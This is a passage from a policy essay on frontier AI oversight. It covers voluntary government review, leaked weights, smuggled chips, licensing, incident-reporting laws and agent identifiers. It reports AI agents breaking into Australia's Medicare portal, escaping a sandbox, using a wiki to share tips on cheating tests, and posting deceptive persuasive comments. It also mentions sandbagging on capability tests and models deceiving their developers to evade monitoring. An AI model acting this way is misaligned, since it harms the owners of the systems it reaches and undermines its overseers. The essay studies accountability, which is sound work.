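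The developer's own staff would also have limited access to the model during the review. This is a rare attempt to restrict internal deployment, but the restriction would start late. A company could use a model internally for months, submit it when it was almost ready to launch, and regain full access within 30 days. A model that the company never planned to release, like the experimental one that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, would have no launch to prompt a review.

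A developer can legally skip the review, but doing so may put it at a disadvantage. In July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was unclear whether the scheme would be truly voluntary. Customers might prefer models that the government has seen, and officials help choose the "trusted partners" who get a model before everyone else. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*, the scheme's force will depend on whether Congress later ties it to government purchasing or export rules. If Congress did, developers might need the review in practice, even though they could still legally refuse it.

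Victoria Espinel, who leads the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that includes major AI developers, welcomed the order's voluntary approach, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026). Critics object to the order for different reasons. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" negotiated behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, argues that rules meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know them. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

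*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI and is rewriting her FRONTIER Act, possibly without its Republican co-author. Under a separate voluntary accord, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies do not need the auditors' permission to release a model.

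### Leaked weights

Even where no government approval is needed, a model's owner can decide who may have a copy. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to a copy. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but said it would keep sharing models with researchers.

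Meta had some copies of the leaked LLaMA weights removed from websites, but it could not recall them all because they had spread through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file can also pass pieces of it to others. There was no central server to shut down. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a cheap portable drive. A developer that sells access to a model can suspend a customer or fix a fault for everyone at once, but it can't do either with leaked copies, and anyone who has a copy can train the model further to remove its refusals.

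Programmers soon had the smaller versions running on ordinary laptops. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta that June, fearing that people would use LLaMA for fraud, malware and harassment. The leak is not known to have caused a major disaster, but this is weak reassurance about newer models, because LLaMA was poor at most of the tasks that now worry governments.

In July 2023, Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and let almost anyone use them commercially, though companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask first. Many developers have since published the weights of much more capable models, including Moonshot with Kimi K3, so nobody now needs to steal a model of LLaMA's quality. But publishing weights is as irreversible as leaking them. The main safety advantage of publishing is that the developer chooses when to release the model and can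 test it for dangerous abilities first.

Leaks matter most for models whose owners still withhold the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of an older Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. A model like Mythos 5.2 could leak the same way if Anthropic ever gave the weights to a customer, even a carefully vetted one.

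### When a company bypasses its own checks

A company can also release a system without the approval that its own rules require. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major releases. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that in late 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing an unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

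Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article came out, it confirmed that some tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, which the safety board had not reviewed beforehand. The evidence in this case is unusually strong because Microsoft has admitted the main fact. There is no public evidence that the tests seriously harmed the people in India who used the model.

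OpenAI's directors did not know about this either. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the independent directors found out when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. She also reported that Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features, when it had approved only one.

The launch of ChatGPT is a weaker example, because it is unclear whether any rule required OpenAI to tell its board beforehand. The launch may have been poor governance without being unauthorised. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of the launch on Twitter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board later, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been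 available for more than eight months. They did not claim that the company had told the directors. The launch did make competitors hurry, and the directors had no chance to raise that risk beforehand.

### Chips without an export licence

American law restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. A Chinese developer might therefore use illegally exported chips to train a model that itself needs no licence. Most of the recent accusations concern Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow companies to ship to China.

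In February 2026, a senior American official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew (The Telegraph India, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*). DeepSeek did not respond, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot on social media of acquiring servers with Blackwell chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Neither official published technical evidence.

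Some evidence came in November from Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights of six models. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes his method, which relies on the random-looking numbers that a program fills a model with at the start of training. A starting value called a seed determines the sequence of numbers, and the number of processor cores on the chip affects where each one goes. Training changes most of these numbers but leaves some almost intact. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts to find the ones that would reproduce the surviving numbers.

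The six models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, and include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4. In a search that large, chance alone should produce a best match about 8 standard deviations above the noise, but the best match for each of the six models was at least 49 above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a real Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows of weights that DePue checked in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and that an older Nvidia chip could not reproduce them. In February the American official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove signs that it had used American chips, but this one apparently remained.

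DePue acknowledges that the traces only show which chips created the starting numbers, and that the developers could in principle have trained the models on other chips. That seems unlikely for six models, since a company with access to Blackwell chips would most want to use them for training, which is the expensive part. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he has not named them, and by mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

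Even if DePue is right about the chips, the developers may not have broken the law. Mahadik (2026) explains in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that some Chinese companies rent computing power in countries such as Malaysia, where Nvidia is allowed to sell Blackwell chips. The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to address this loophole on 16 November, after all six models had come out. Nobody can tell from the models' weights where the chips were or who paid for them.

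Prosecutors have better evidence that smuggling takes place. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced that Haochun Hsu and his Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It also accused others of replacing Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company, "SANDKYAN", according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*.

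A larger case concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager and a contractor. According to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers on the group's instructions, and that at least $510 million worth went to China. To fool inspectors, workers allegedly loosened the serial-number labels on the real servers with hair dryers and moved the labels to dummies.

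The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that the contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November. The sales manager is a fugitive. Super Micro, which prosecutors have not charged, says the alleged conduct broke its rules. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them. DePue's results do not support the claim that Alibaba uses smuggled Blackwell chips, because Alibaba's newest readable models appear to come from an older generation of chips.

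DePue estimates that Kimi K3 needed 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, at roughly $70,000 per chip. At that price, $510 million would buy about 7,300 chips, enough for two such projects at once. Prosecutors in these cases have not connected any shipment to a particular model.

Whether exporting a chip is illegal also depends on politics. In December 2025, the same month prosecutors announced Hsu's guilty plea, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, one of the chips Hsu had exported. By May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. In June, Collins (2026) reported in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* that the White House had held off blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions with China.

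### Should frontier developers need a licence?

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicines. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. More than 100 people died. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), which recounts this history, proposes similar approval for frontier AI. The comparison is useful because the company chose its own tests and did not include one for toxicity.

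The proposal draws on how American officials certify aircraft. A developer would need a regulator's authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. To get it, the developer would have to describe the model, predict its abilities and show that its security was adequate. The regulator would monitor training and agree with the developer on a list of requirements for release. The developer would then run an experiment for each requirement, and could release the model only if the model met them all. Approval would come with conditions on how people could use the model and what the developer must keep monitoring.

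Such a system could weaken the incentive to race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer cuts safety because a rival might overtake it by taking fewer precautions. If no developer could release an AI model below a minimum safety standard, developers would gain nothing by cutting safety further. The regulator would also learn about a dangerous model before the public was exposed to it, when a developer's secrecy does the most harm.

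The most common objection is that licences protect large companies. The paperwork costs a startup about as much as it costs a large company, which has more lawyers and more contact with officials. The American review supports this worry, since only a handful of companies reportedly attended the briefing on the framework. Altman and Amodei's support for some form of approval in 2023 is also suspicious, because their companies were already ahead. Even if they were sincere, their proposals could still keep competitors out.

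One reply is that a high threshold would spare startups. When *Certified Safe* came out, the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train, so the companies under review could afford to comply. Protecting incumbents might make a race safer, since adding competitors raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model, but having fewer developers would also raise prices and leave fewer independent models to check one another's work. Publishing the rules would be a better response to favouritism, but Washington has not done so.

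Licensing might also lead some developers to work in secret. A developer that needs a licence only to release a model can avoid the requirement by keeping the model inside the company, where outsiders know least about it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that developers might deploy models internally without approval, so it proposes requiring permission before training. But someone would still have to detect unauthorised training, and a developer could move to another country. The Super Micro case suggests that determined people can deceive inspectors for a while, even about something as bulky as a server, but that large schemes involve enough invoices, shipments and accomplices for investigators to uncover them. Licensing would probably stop most established companies from training in secret but do less to stop a hostile state.

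It is also hard to decide which models need a licence. Computing power is easy to measure, and a standard estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of active weights times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 50 billion active weights and 30 trillion tokens would take

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. With 40 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ and cross the threshold. The smaller training run would not be much safer, and a developer could make up some of the difference with better methods or distillation.

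Regulators could test for dangerous abilities instead, as the NSA is supposed to. This measures the danger more directly, but a developer cannot run the test until it has trained at least part of the model. If the test is public, developers can train their models to appear less capable on it, and if it is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it fairly. A threshold based on being "state-of-the-art" could also miss models that are still dangerous. Anthropic has warned that competitors could match its Mythos Preview model within a year, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By then such a model might no longer be state-of-the-art, but it would be just as good at finding security flaws. A fixed list of dangerous abilities would work better, with regulators using computing power only to decide which models to test.

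The power to refuse a licence can also be abused. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that officials could use even the voluntary review against companies in conflict with the administration. The Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* recommends instead that developers choose private auditors and that the Federal Trade Commission punish companies that break their public promises. That would make political retaliation harder, but a developer could choose a lenient auditor, and the commission could act only after a promise was broken. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse less likely while still letting a regulator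 stop a release.

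## Who answers for a system whose existence or maker is hidden?

If a hidden AI system causes harm, its developer will often have to answer for the harm only if the developer comes forward. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website, and the government found out 83 days later from an email OpenAI sent. Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents, but California defines these so narrowly that this break-in would probably not qualify.

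### What has to go right

To hold a developer accountable for harm its AI system causes, an outsider must know that the system exists, link the harmful act to it, link the system to the developer, and have the power to compel an answer or a remedy.

Secrecy can interrupt any of these. For example, a secret trading agent running on servers rented under a false company name might make a small bank's shares collapse. A regulator that has never heard of the agent may blame nervous investors. If it does suspect an agent, it still has to match the trades to one, and the logs it needs are on servers it hasn't found. Finding the servers may reveal only the false name. Even if an informer identifies the maker, the maker may be in another country, have deleted the logs, or have broken no law.

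A victim usually notices the damage first, then tries to trace it to the system and its maker, so an agent that does no obvious damage may never prompt an investigation.

Developers can also lose track of their own agents. Fortune reports that OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board for tips on cheating in the company's tests, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI discussed the wiki incident publicly only after Reuters reported it. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the company's explanation that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour.

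### The break-in at Medicare

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. A minister released the documents in November at a senator's request.

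The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time (still 18 June in California, the date other accounts give), it turned to a website that publishes Medicare statistics. It found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

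OpenAI noticed the break-in only when it reviewed billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message about 36 hours later and took the portal offline on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard on 19 September, and he told the public later that month.

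OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the break-in and about 29 more to report it, and officials then took nine days to tell their prime minister. During those 29 days, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government server but the server's owner did not, so anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The email therefore completed the first three steps of accountability at once, and without it Australia might have completed none of them.

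Kwon was also asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. He answered that staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He said the company now monitors models in training in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company would in future share what it knew about an incident even if it did not yet understand it. Early reports will contain more mistakes, but they let a victim start fixing a vulnerability before anyone knows exactly how an agent exploited it.

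Like OpenAI, the government wanted discretion. The released messages show its staff worrying that the company would announce the break-in before they were ready. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security said he would seek a promise that OpenAI would publish nothing "without mutual agreement".

The messages also cast doubt on an early reassurance from the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. In September, he described the agent's contact with three other Australian websites as "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. One belonged to the Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles may have been right that the agent saw only public information there, but apparently because its attempt to get more had failed.

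### Did anyone have the power to make OpenAI answer?

Even after Australia knew what had happened and who was responsible, it had trouble holding anyone to account. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to report such break-ins, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a task force was to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence. But hacking offences are usually written for a person who meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agent to do so. Federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*,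 an article reposted on the aggregator site Head Topics.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, without publishing the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), an unsigned blog post that quotes several of the recommendations, describes a possible new offence of "failure to prevent". A company could be guilty if its model engaged in harmful conduct that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the harm.

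The government also plans to create a regulator that could impose large penalties, and to require frontier developers to report incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law or start date yet, and that the government has not said which companies the law would cover. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

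### The comments on Reddit

People may also fail at the first step because they mistake an AI system for a person. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Users there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, so the researchers could count deltas to measure how persuasive the AI-written comments were.

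They used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to write more than 1,700 comments in three styles. Some were generic replies. Others were tailored to the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had previously won deltas. A researcher checked each comment before posting it, but some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a male rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

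A university ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It warned that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers thought disclosure would spoil the experiment, since people might argue differently if they knew they were talking to a machine.

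The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after they had finished it. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but at first replied that the study had yielded important insights at minimal risk and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. In late April the moderators told the forum's members, and there was an outcry. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. The researchers then agreed not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

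The researchers' draft claimed that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. No journal had reviewed the draft, and their decision not to publish it makes the claim harder to check.

The moderators got a result because they were dealing with a university, which had a complaints procedure and a reputation to protect. A political campaign or an intelligence service running the same accounts would presumably never have told the moderators about them. The models came from three well-known companies, but knowing this would not have identified the people who used them to deceive the forum. For a humanlike agent, the person or organisation operating it may matter more than the company that trained its model.

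### What the law makes developers disclose

The strongest American requirements in force come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a general model using more than 10²⁶ operations, even if the developer has released nothing. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment.

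New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply.

| Law | Whom it covers | Which incidents developers report, and to whom | When it applies |
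|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for large companies | "Critical safety incidents", to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | Critical safety incidents, to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | Companies that put a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (within 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm) | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |

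If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Polk notes that New York, like California, requires incident reports from all frontier developers, not just large ones.

The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

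- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from certain kinds of dangerous conduct;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

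The Medicare agent injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. No published account describes it deceiving OpenAI. So OpenAI could probably have kept the break-in secret without violating the incident rule. If the rule had applied, the company would have had to report by about 27 August, two weeks before it did. New York's deadline would have been about 15 August. But neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, which owned the server.

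Both deadlines depend on the developer finding the incident. In California, the 15 days begin when the developer discovers it, and OpenAI discovered this one only by searching billions of old runs. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Punishment could discourage searching, because a developer might prefer not to find evidence against itself. The Australian review recommends exploring protections for companies that report incidents and near misses. The proposed offence would also encourage companies to search if courts decided that "reasonable steps" included checking what one's agents had done. Protections without the offence would still leave a careless company free not to search.

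SB 53's fines are unlikely to deter a large developer. The maximum is $1 million per violation. OpenAI says it is spending over $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past behaviour, so two days of review would cost it more than the maximum fine for one failure to report what it found. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### How much would officials learn about an unreleased model?

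California's SB 53 goes further than most laws on internal use. A large developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. Officials must restrict the summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot request them under the state's freedom of information law. In effect, a developer can keep this information from rivals but not from the officials who oversee it.

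But under SB 53, the developer carries out the risk assessment and writes the summary itself, and it doesn't have to list its models. An official could learn that a company had considered the risk of an agent evading its monitoring without learning that the agent had been running for six months. The law also doesn't create a register of developers, so the state depends on secretive ones to identify themselves. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would fall below the revenue threshold and owe no summaries, even if it were doing the kind of hidden research the rule is meant to expose.

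The public learns less than officials do. A developer must publish a report when it releases a frontier model, but may black out what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to explain what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years. From 2027, the state will also publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies. The summary may show that developers are losing control of their models more often, but customers could not use it to avoid the developer with the worst record.

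Incident reports in both states must at least state whether the incident involved internal use, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains for New York. Officials can then tell whether the harm came from a model or version that outsiders might not know about.

The EU's rules are weaker for models that companies keep in-house. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office a detailed report on a model by the time it puts the model on the market. If it keeps the model for its own research, it may never have to submit that report. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers such use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* sets out arguments on both sides.

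### Who checks what developers write?

SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an official with only the developer's account would struggle to recognise one. The law requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and how far they were involved with each new model, but it does not require the developer to hire any.

Developers voluntarily publish little about the safety of their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, which researchers from several universities published in February 2026, examined 30 widely used agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. Some developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but a customer or victim cannot tell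 them apart from developers that ran none.

Outside evaluators can fill this gap only if they can publish what they find. In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to release their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI said much the same a few days later. But until at least 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The negotiators also discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

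The companies' main reason is that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to a rival. They have some grounds for worry, since many of their disputes began when somebody changed jobs. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not describe all its arrangements, and that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. The exception is firms new to its models, whose reports Anthropic can insist on approving until they know the models better. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said it normally cuts confidential details, and that evaluators are free to mention any large cuts. One of the anonymous sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

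Letting a developer remove secrets from an evaluator's report is much easier to defend than letting it approve the conclusions. An evaluator could report that a developer had missed three warnings without revealing anything about how it trained its model. But the company usually decides what counts as secret. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, such redactions kept most of its best evidence out of the public version, though METR could still publish its conclusions. A neutral third party, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, could settle disputes over individual cuts.

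Banning evaluators from working at more than one laboratory would protect secrets but reduce safety. An evaluator who has seen several developers' containment can recognise when one developer's is unusually weak. The ban would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single client, and so possibly less willing to criticise it.

### Would it help to give every agent an identifier?

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, much like a car's number plate. Anyone dealing with that copy could use the identifier to find out about the system, and an investigator could use it to learn whom to contact after an incident.

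On the web, this could work through a digital signature. The developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its servers use the secret key to sign every request an agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Nobody can forge the signature without the secret key. If the website keeps its logs, it can later show that a request came from a particular company's agent, and the company can use the identifier to find out which agent sent it and what task that agent was working on.

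With such a system, Services Australia could have traced the strange requests to OpenAI, but only if it had noticed them, which it did not. An identifier could also have helped beforehand, because a website can refuse signed requests from agents for its more sensitive pages. The signature would have to come from equipment that the agent could not alter, since an agent that gets around an access restriction might also remove a signature. If an agent escaped its sandbox and reached the internet by another route, as the Hugging Face agents did, its requests might carry no signature.

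Identifiers are even less effective against somebody who wants to hide. The Zurich researchers would have left them off, because their experiment depended on people not knowing they were dealing with AI. Anyone running a copied model on their own computers could do the same. A website could require all visitors to prove they were human or a registered agent, but this would also harm people who need anonymity, such as dissidents. A public register might also show rivals how many agents a company was running and where. One compromise would be to let anyone check that an agent had a responsible owner, but reveal the owner's name only to an investigator with a court order.

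So identifiers work best for linking acts to systems and makers when the maker cooperates. They are still useful, since most of the known break-ins came from large developers that later accepted responsibility. Few agents identify themselves. The AI Agent Index found that 21 of the 30 agents it covered had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI.

### Employees who know

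People who work on a hidden system can reveal that it exists even if its developer has given it no identifier. But contracts can discourage them from speaking. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put departing staff at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after Vox reported it.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from using contracts, rules or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting a danger. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve a crime, so the law could protect an engineer who reported a reckless but legal test. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports internally,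 send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors every quarter, except any director the report accuses.

If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This demanding standard would help employees in cases like those of Gruendel and Kim, who say Figure and xAI fired them over safety, because an employer can nearly always point to some fault in a person's work.

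SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a secret project may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 does not mention contractors. It protects covered employees who report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but not those who go to a journalist or a foreign government. It would therefore probably not have protected a member of OpenAI's security team who had told Australia about the Medicare break-in in August.

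## Could rivals hold each other back, and could a secret project be found?

Rival AI developers have tested each other's models and share some safety findings. Some of their leaders promised in autumn 2026 to slow down, but those promises are voluntary. An explicit agreement between American companies could break antitrust law, and an agreement with China would need a way to detect cheating. Governments could probably find a very large secret training run, but the hardware needed to train a model like Kimi K3 might fit inside an ordinary industrial building.

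### What rivals already do together

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more mistakes. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting tricks for getting around their refusals. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests, but thought o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall.

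Each company learned something from tests it had not designed, but no launch depended on the results. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the companies tested only models they had already released. By the time the companies published their findings that August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which was not part of the exercise. Anthropic had meanwhile cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service.

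Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Chinese developers are not members. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement to exchange information about threats, weaknesses and worrying capabilities. Felstead notes that very few details about how this works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member would warn the others about an embarrassing incident.

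### When does a safety agreement become collusion?

Agreeing to slow down is legally riskier than sharing test results. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But they usually skip this weighing and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

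Courts are also unsympathetic to the idea that competition itself is dangerous. An American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

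Felstead analyses a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop working on it, and other developers would pause similar work until they had adequate safeguards. The legal risk depends on why the other developers pause.

| Version of the scheme | Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
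|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals | Considerable, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output |
| Mutual auditor | A contract with an auditor who also tests its rivals | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

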